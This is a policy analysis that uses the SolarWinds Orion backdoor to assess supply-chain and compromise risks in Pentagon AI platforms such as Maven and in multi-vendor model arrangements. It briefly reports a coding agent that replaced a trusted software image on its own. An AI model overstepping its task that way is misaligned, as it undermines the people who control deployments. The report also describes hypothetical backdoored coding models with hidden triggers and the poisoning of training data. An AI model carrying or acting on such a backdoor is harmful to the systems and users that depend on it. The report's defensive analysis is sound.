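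The backdoor did nothing for 12 days after installation, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. It then looked for monitoring and research tools and shut itself down if it found any on its list, so a security laboratory testing the update could easily have seen a normal program. On other machines, it sent information about the network to an internet address the intruders controlled, in traffic that imitated Orion's own. The intruders used this information to choose which customers to attack.

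On the networks they chose, the intruders attacked the systems that control who can log in. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* explains how they stole the certificate used to confirm users' identities. With it they could issue themselves valid login tokens and read other people's email. Removing Orion at that point would not have ended their access.

Orion was especially useful to the attackers because administrators commonly gave it what CISA calls "pervasive privileges" so that it could see and manage everything on the network. The signature got the backdoor past customers' defenses, and Orion's privileges helped the attackers extend their control from one server to much more of the network.

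FireEye, rather than SolarWinds or the government, discovered the attack. The security company, which used Orion, found the tampered updates in late 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network, and told SolarWinds in December, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later acknowledged two customers had sent support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack. On December 13, more than eight months after the first tainted update, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected devices.

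The delay also destroyed evidence. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* describes how agencies had kept their logs for different lengths of time, which limited what investigators could establish. CISA later advised organizations that rebuilt Orion to keep its logs for at least 180 days. Even that would have been too short in 2020, because an agency with exactly 180 days of logs on December 13 would have had none from before mid-June, and SolarWinds had stopped distributing the tainted updates by then.

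### From 18,000 customers to fewer than 100

About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded a tainted version of its software. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, the company later estimated that the intruders had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of those 18,000, or less than 0.6 percent.

The government's count was slightly higher. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who was leading the response, said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. She gave that figure in February, three months before the company gave its own, and expected the investigation to take several more months. The figure may also include organizations that the same intruders entered by other routes. CISA found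 cases where they had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator credentials, and some victims didn't use Orion.

Some customers escaped because they never installed the download. Others had put Orion on isolated networks, where the backdoor couldn't reach its operators. The intruders apparently passed over most of the rest. The number of victims was small mostly because the intruders wanted intelligence from a few valuable targets, so it is little evidence of how well customers defended themselves. GAO points out that the intruders had enough access to do something far more destructive.

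### The Pentagon's 560 copies

SolarWinds counted the Pentagon, all five military services and the National Security Agency among its customers, according to Marine Corps Times' *Reported Russian hack of US systems has implications for DoD network security* (2020). In April 2021 David McKeown, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, told a Senate subcommittee that the department had been running 1,500 copies of Orion, 560 of which contained the backdoor. The department's sensors had detected no sign that anyone had used it, Federal News Network reports. In a few cases the department sent specialists to search more thoroughly, and they also found nothing.

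In their written testimony, *Future Cybersecurity Architectures*, McKeown, Joyce and Chase (2021) state more firmly that the Pentagon's network "was not compromised". They also accept that having the tainted software installed greatly increased the risk of intruders moving through trusted parts of the network.

This account deserves more weight than the December 2020 press reports, mentioned by FedScoop, that parts of the Pentagon had been compromised, because McKeown and his colleagues had searched for four more months and had access to the systems. But they relied mainly on sensors, which these intruders were good at avoiding. The most obvious independent check, the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022), is classified. The public evidence is good support for "no sign of compromise" but weaker support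 for "not compromised."

Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director at the time, gave some of the credit to the way the Pentagon runs its networks. A single command can order every service to install a patch, check for intruders and report back. In AFCEA's *DISA and JFHQ-DODIN's Orchestrated Response to SolarWinds*, Major General Yee, assistant to the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, confirmed that the Pentagon found no compromise but still had to spend resources on the hack. Investigating a suspect AI model would probably take longer, because someone would have to go back through the code and reports it had produced.

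### Which AI tools resemble Orion

The table compares Orion with three ways the military might use AI. The entries for AI are judgments based on how the tools work, because no comparable attack on a military AI system is publicly known.

| | Orion in 2020 | Coding agent with access to a build server | AI platform that a contractor updates | Static model on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
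| How a change arrives | Signed download from the vendor | Through the agent's account, at any time | New release from the contractor | Whole new file, brought in by hand after tests |
| Privileges | Broad, across the network | Can include changing software just before release | Often broad access to data | None without the tools around it |
| Can experts inspect it? | Yes, once they knew where to look | They can inspect its changes if it leaves a record | They can inspect the software but not the model's reasoning | They can test it but can't read the weights like code |
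| How many receive a bad version | About 18,000 customers | Everyone who installs the software it helped build | Every user of that release | Every network that accepts the file |
| Time to detection | About eight months | Days if a reviewer sees the change, otherwise unknown | Hours for an outage, unknown for a subtle change | Unknown, and very long if the trigger is rare |

The coding agent is the closest match to the SolarWinds case. The SolarWinds intruders had to write a program that could wait on the build server and replace a file at the right moment. An agent with permission to run commands on that server could already do this, so an attacker would only have to trick it. The OpenAI agent that replaced a trusted software image in July 2026 did something similar without any attacker.

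An agent that works only through the repository is much safer, because its changes stay there for a reviewer to read. The danger comes from anything an agent can alter after the review. A software factory can reduce this risk by keeping agents off the server that makes the final package. It can also build each release twice, on separate machines, and compare the results. If the intruders had controlled only one of two SolarWinds build servers, the packages would not have matched. This check requires a build process that gives identical output every time, which takes some effort to set up.

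Even if the language model in a platform such as Maven never changes, the platform's contractor keeps updating the software that connects the model to data, filters its answers and carries out its commands. This is ordinary code with wide access, and somebody who took over the contractor's build server could tamper with it just as the Russians tampered with Orion. Testing each release before it goes onto a classified network would catch many faults, but the Orion backdoor stayed dormant for 12 days, so a one-week test would have missed it.

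Orion's customers could decline to install an update, and some did. A vendor-run cloud removes that protection because a hosted service can change for every user at once, although nobody has to find 560 copies of a bad version afterward.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A static model on an isolated network is much less like Orion, because the lab that made it has no live connection to it. The SolarWinds intruders needed a two-way connection to receive the backdoor's reports, which they used to choose their victims, and to send those victims new tools later. An attacker inside an AI lab would have to put the whole attack into the model file beforehand and wouldn't learn whether it had worked.

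Isolating a network protects it against some backdoors, but not all. The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software was harmless on isolated networks because it had to contact its operators. A backdoor in a coding model may not need to contact anyone. If the model writes weaker login checks whenever a file names a certain radar, it will do so on an isolated network too, and the bad code will leave the network inside the finished radar software.

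Cleaning up after a compromised model could also be harder. CISA listed five tainted versions of Orion, and administrators could search for them by number. They could search for a bad model version by its cryptographic fingerprint, but deleting the model would not remove the code it had written.

The model might even be replaced before anyone suspected it. A lab that released a new model every two months would have released about four more in the eight months it took to discover the attack on Orion. If the Pentagon deleted each old version, investigators could not test the one they suspected. Keeping the old weights in secure storage would cost little.

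### A bad update with no attacker

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, the company that analyzed SolarWinds' build server, sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers around the world. Nobody had attacked the company. The software ran with deep access to each computer, as security software usually does, so a mistake by the vendor could stop the whole machine.

In some ways this was the opposite of the SolarWinds attack. The damage was obvious almost at once, it affected customers regardless of their intelligence value, and it didn't leave them wondering whether a spy was still reading their email.

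Accidents and attacks also need different remedies. A vendor can guard very well against accidents by installing an update on a few hundred computers, watching them for a day, and stopping the rollout if they crash. That would have done nothing against the Orion backdoor, which stayed dormant for 12 days and which the attackers then used against only a minority of customers.

Releasing an AI update to one site first is likewise better at catching obvious faults than hidden ones. Suppose a contractor adds a filter to Maven that mistakenly blocks every request containing the word "ammunition". If one headquarters gets the filter first, its staff will complain within hours, and the other commands will never have the problem. A filter that secretly copied requests to an outsider could run there for months without a complaint.

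It makes more sense to limit what an updated product can do once it is running than to delay all updates, and neither case is a good argument for delay. A customer who waited a month before installing each Orion update would still have installed the tainted ones, half a year before anybody knew about them. A delay long enough to avoid them would have left known flaws unrepaired for most of a year. Even while responding to the attack, CISA told Orion's remaining users to install future updates within 48 hours.

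The Pentagon's response went in that direction. McKeown and colleagues argued for speeding up "zero trust", in which the network refuses access by default and keeps checking every user, device and program even after letting them in. This would have made it harder for a tampered Orion server to reach anything it didn't normally use. Zero trust is weaker against valid stolen credentials, which the SolarWinds intruders used heavily. Stopping them then depends on detecting unusual account activity, which is harder to spot when an AI agent opens thousands of files for legitimate reasons.

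### The rules that followed, and what became of them

The government also tried to make vendors more careful. Following a May 2021 executive order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, told agencies in September 2022 to have their software vendors sign an attestation that they followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Officials also encouraged the use of software bills of materials, which list a product's components.

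OMB withdrew the attestation requirement on January 23, 2026. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) calls the old system "unproven and burdensome" and says it neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now decides whether to use the form and whether to require component lists in its contracts, but all agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.

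The memorandum says that if an agency asks a cloud vendor for a component list, the list should cover what is running in the service. This matters for hosted AI because an agency could otherwise have an accurate list for the version it bought in March but not know what software was handling its requests in June.

There is little evidence on whether the attestations worked. Vought gives no figures for their costs or benefits. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that they were a great burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he writes that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly have met the standard anyway, and that the form covered only a subset of the practices in the government's own framework. Vought and Lipner are both giving opinions. The form was in use for only 22 months, too short a time to measure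 its effect on an attack as rare as this one.

The form probably wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack. The company didn't know about the intruders' program on its build server and could have signed the form in good faith. A component list wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, because the intruders had hidden it in one of Orion's own files. At best, the form might have pushed SolarWinds to protect its build server better.

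Detection may have improved more than prevention. According to HSToday, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had become better at detecting and limiting major attacks since 2020 but still had work to do. That finding doesn't depend on the attestations, so withdrawing them wouldn't necessarily undo the progress.

The change in January may also have mattered less for military command systems than for office software. The law that gives OMB authority over agencies' information security excludes national security systems, as GAO notes, so the attestation rule probably never applied to a system like Maven. In September 2026, eight months after OMB made component lists optional for other agencies, the Pentagon issued a software instruction that requires them.

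Lists of installed products are most useful after someone finds a flaw and administrators need to locate the affected product, but the lists have to be accurate. DoD OIG (2025) examined how parts of the Pentagon responded to later flaws in remote-access devices made by Ivanti. One part of the department kept using the devices despite orders from the central network command, because its inventory listed them under another manufacturer, Juniper. The Pentagon would have the same problem if it ordered every unit to stop using one version of an AI model and some units didn't know which model their software used.

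## How shared models and platforms change the size of a compromise

When many military systems depend on one component, an intruder who takes it over can harm all of them at once, as happened to SolarWinds' customers. But sharing also leaves fewer components to defend.

### Twenty systems, one component

In a hypothetical example, 20 military systems each depend on a component with a 1 percent chance of compromise in any year. The 1 percent is illustrative, not an estimate of any real risk. The example assumes that a compromised component ruins every system that uses it, that all 20 systems are equally valuable, and that one compromise doesn't make another more likely.

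If each of the 20 systems has its own component, the military loses an average of 0.2 systems a year (20 × 0.01). It has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one system in a given year, but effectively no chance of losing all 20. If all 20 share one component, the average is still 0.2, but each year the military has a 99 percent chance of losing no systems and a 1 percent chance of losing all of them.

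A shared component can therefore look safer than it is. Over ten years, an office watching both arrangements would expect about two losses among the separate systems but would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none on the shared one.

Adding vendors helps or hurts depending on what each vendor's product can reach. In the table, each vendor has a 1 percent risk. The last row adds a gateway, which also has a 1 percent risk. A gateway is software that passes every request to a model and returns the answer.

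| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance of losing all 20 | Average systems lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate components | 18% | Effectively zero | 0.2 |
| One shared component | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Three vendors, each reaching all 20 systems | 3% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Three vendors, each serving a third | 3% | One in a million | 0.2 |
| Three vendors, each serving a third, behind one gateway | 4% | 1% | 0.4 |

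If each of the three vendors can reach all 20 systems, an attacker has three ways in and the chance of losing every system triples. If each vendor serves only a third of the systems, compromising one vendor exposes at most seven. But routing all the vendors through a single gateway returns the chance of losing all 20 to 1 percent, regardless of the number of vendors.

Officers who can switch freely among three vendors can keep working when one vendor withdraws its model or the model stops working. They lose service only if all three fail, which at these odds is a one-in-a-million event. But giving every vendor access to everything also makes it easier to steal secrets, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of the three.

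In practice, compromises aren't fully independent. AI labs train on overlapping text from the public web, so the same few hundred poisoned documents could reach several labs' models. The risk to a shared component might also be higher than 1 percent, because attackers gain more from compromising it, or lower, because it may have better defenders.

### What the May agreements diversified

By the time the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies in May 2026, its research chief, Michael, had concluded that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". DefenseScoop reports that he told CNBC the department now had several ways to get AI, through open and proprietary models and through infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

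A question typed into Maven passes through several layers besides the model. The officer first logs in through an identity system. Palantir's platform then finds the data she is allowed to see, and its AIP layer, the gateway, sends her question to a model on a cloud company's servers. The table shows which of these layers the agreements diversified. The effects of a compromise are inferred from what each layer does.

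| Layer | Did the agreements diversify it? | What an intruder who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, with models from several companies | Give bad answers in every application that uses that model |
| Model gateway | No, Maven still uses Palantir's AIP | Read or change requests and answers for all the models |
| Platform | No, Maven is still Palantir's | Show false data to users, whichever model they choose |
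| Cloud host | Partly, though it isn't public which companies could take over Maven's hosting | Shut down or alter whatever runs on its servers |
| Identity system | No, the agreements supply AI and computing | Log in as legitimate users, possibly on many systems |

Maven's language models have become more varied. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on October 11 that the department was using OpenAI, Google and xAI models, along with open-weight ones like Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build AI applications choose which model to use.

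That resembles the arrangement in which each vendor serves a share of the systems, but the shares may be unequal. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT versions "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, Vincent reports. If 16 of 20 applications used ChatGPT, a fault in ChatGPT would affect 80 percent of them, even with three other models available.

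The Pentagon's two main AI platforms may also have become more alike. In early 2026 GenAI.mil offered only Gemini, while Maven's language tools ran on Claude, so a fault in either model would have affected only one platform. Now both platforms have ChatGPT and Grok. They may run different versions, but if OpenAI's training left the same weakness in several versions, it could appear at about the same time in a contracting office using GenAI.mil and a targeting cell using Maven.

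Palantir is still an intermediary between AI labs and the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) described the company in March as the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude, and it now provides the other labs' models to Maven's users too. An officer who distrusts ChatGPT's summary of a report can ask Grok to check it. But if someone has tampered with Palantir's AIP so that it removes two enemy units from every report before passing the report to a model, both summaries will omit those units.

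### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models protects against wrong answers only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

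Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A customer who buys the best model from each of three labs may therefore get three models that make many of the same errors.

Suppose two models each misread 5 percent of intelligence reports. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread only 0.25 percent of reports. But suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. They would then agree on a wrong answer for 1.5 percent of reports, or 15 in every 1,000. An officer who treated agreement as confirmation would accept all 15 wrong answers.

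The study tested models older than the ones now in Maven, using standard test questions and a résumé-screening task. It is good evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently, but it can't show how often they would make the same mistakes on military reports. The Pentagon could measure that by giving all its models the same few thousand reports and counting the mistakes they share.

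A second model still has some value as a check. In the example, one model would be right and the other wrong on 5 percent of reports, and the officer would know from each disagreement to look at the original. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that comparing models also teaches users that they don't all work the same way. She made the point while welcoming the May agreements as "long overdue".

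Models from different labs can make correlated errors, but if an insider at one lab plants a backdoor, other labs' models won't normally contain it. Checking important answers with another company's model is therefore probably more useful for catching sabotage than for catching errors caused by an ambiguous report that confuses every model.

### Removing Claude

The removal of Claude is the best available evidence of how dependent the military was on one model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become. CSIS quotes Michael as saying, "We were single-threaded on one vendor." He said he couldn't just turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

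Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline fell on September 1 or 2, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates her memo March 5 and press reports date it March 6. She gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance within the 180 days, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026).

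Davies told officials to start with the systems that support the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. That doesn't show that Claude was running in those systems, since a department-wide memo would list its priorities whether or not anyone had found Claude there.

The memo also allowed exemptions for "mission-critical activities" where "no viable alternative exists". Only Davies could grant one, and the requesting unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He said contractors may struggle to ensure that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. Code stays in a product after the company stops using the model or tool it came from, so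 replacing the model behind a chat window doesn't solve that problem.

The number of exemptions would be a good measure of dependence, because each one would cover a task for which the Pentagon had found no substitute. The public accounts of the removal don't include that number.

In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps sounded less concerned. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that on March 20 the director of Project Dynamis, the Corps' effort to modernize command and control, said the Marines would not use Claude in the system. Marines could still use the shared map and the image detections, which don't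 come from a language model.

Accounts conflict on when Claude left Maven. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In early October, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the previous week, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was part of Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

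The sources included former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, and some may have been describing how Maven worked earlier in the year. Michael may also have counted an application as moved once another model was available for it, even if some users kept using Claude. He put the remaining classified work at about 10 percent, so some use of Claude in September is consistent with both accounts.

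On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and about five weeks after the deadline in Davies' memo. Nobody has publicly explained the delay.

Michael gave a narrower answer on November 20. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and ruled out supply chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as finding security flaws with Mythos. The California court cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, and a BBC source said Pentagon employees used it throughout the dispute. If the department still uses Mythos, Claude's replacements may not be good enough at finding security flaws.

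Anthropic's legal dispute with the government could still reopen the choice of vendor. On November 18 the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon could keep buying from its new suppliers.

### How hard was the replacement?

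Sankar said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. Kahn drew almost the opposite conclusion from the delay, telling the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play" and that removing them "can be painful". Both could be right if engineers spent months on the replacement and commanders barely noticed. But Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models, and he says this ability is driving its commercial growth. To test his claim, the Pentagon would have to compare errors and delays in the same tasks before and after the change.

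The removal was also an easier test than a real compromise would be. Claude kept working while engineers installed and tested its replacements, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. If the Pentagon had discovered a backdoor in Claude on February 28, the day the war with Iran began, it would have had to either keep using a model it couldn't trust or go without a language model on its classified networks.

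With several models in Maven, the Pentagon should now be able to do better. It has already connected the models to the classified systems, which Michael said was the slow part. But an application built around ChatGPT may have instructions and tests that suit only ChatGPT, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't spend a week adjusting them for Grok. The department could test how well applications switch models by turning off one model for a day during an exercise and recording which applications recover, how long they take and whether their answers get worse.

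A fault in Palantir's platform would be much harder to deal with, because the May agreements don't provide a substitute for Maven. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. These are the vendor's figures, but if they are even roughly right, a headquarters that lost Maven could not quickly return to its former pace, and it might no longer have 50 people who know how to do the planning by hand.

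### The case for one platform

Being separate didn't necessarily make older military systems safer. Stanley said in March that before Maven, staff worked across "about eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right", according to CSIS.

Those systems formed a chain. A target might go from an image viewer to a map and then to a list of available aircraft, so an intruder in any one of them could corrupt the result. If eight systems each had a 1 percent yearly risk of compromise, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 7.7 percent a year. A single platform that replaced all eight and had a 3 percent yearly risk would be safer for the headquarters using it.

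A single platform is also easier to manage. Administrators review one set of accounts, patch one release, and can follow a user's actions in one log. With ten systems, a flaw can stay open for years in a forgotten one. The mislabeled Ivanti devices show how easily that happens.

People who copied data between the old systems could catch errors. A sergeant retyping a list of launchers might notice that 12 had become 120, while software passes the wrong number along instantly unless somebody has written a check for it. But retyping could also introduce such errors.

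Every combatant command now uses Maven, so the argument for consolidation is weaker across the whole military than for a single headquarters. If each command used to have its own older tools, a compromise might have stayed in one region, but the Pentagon gave up much less of that containment by merging them if the commands all used the same eight or nine systems.

Much also depends on whether losing every system at once is worse than losing the same number one at a time. In the example with 20 systems, if losing all of them does exactly 20 times the harm of losing one, a shared component is the better choice if its yearly risk is below 1 percent. But commanders who lose one system can usually rely on the others, so losing all 20 in wartime might do 100 times the harm of losing one. To break even, the shared component would then need a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, one-fifth that of each separate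 component.

Better defenses could plausibly make a platform five times as safe. The Pentagon could make the comparison much clearer by having the same testers attack Maven and some of the systems it replaced, and recording how often they got in and how far they could go from one stolen account. Testers should also attack the gateway and the identity system, since adding AI vendors protects neither.

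Waiting for real incidents would take far too long to give a useful estimate of the risk. If Maven went ten years without a known compromise, its yearly risk could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming the Pentagon would have detected any compromise.
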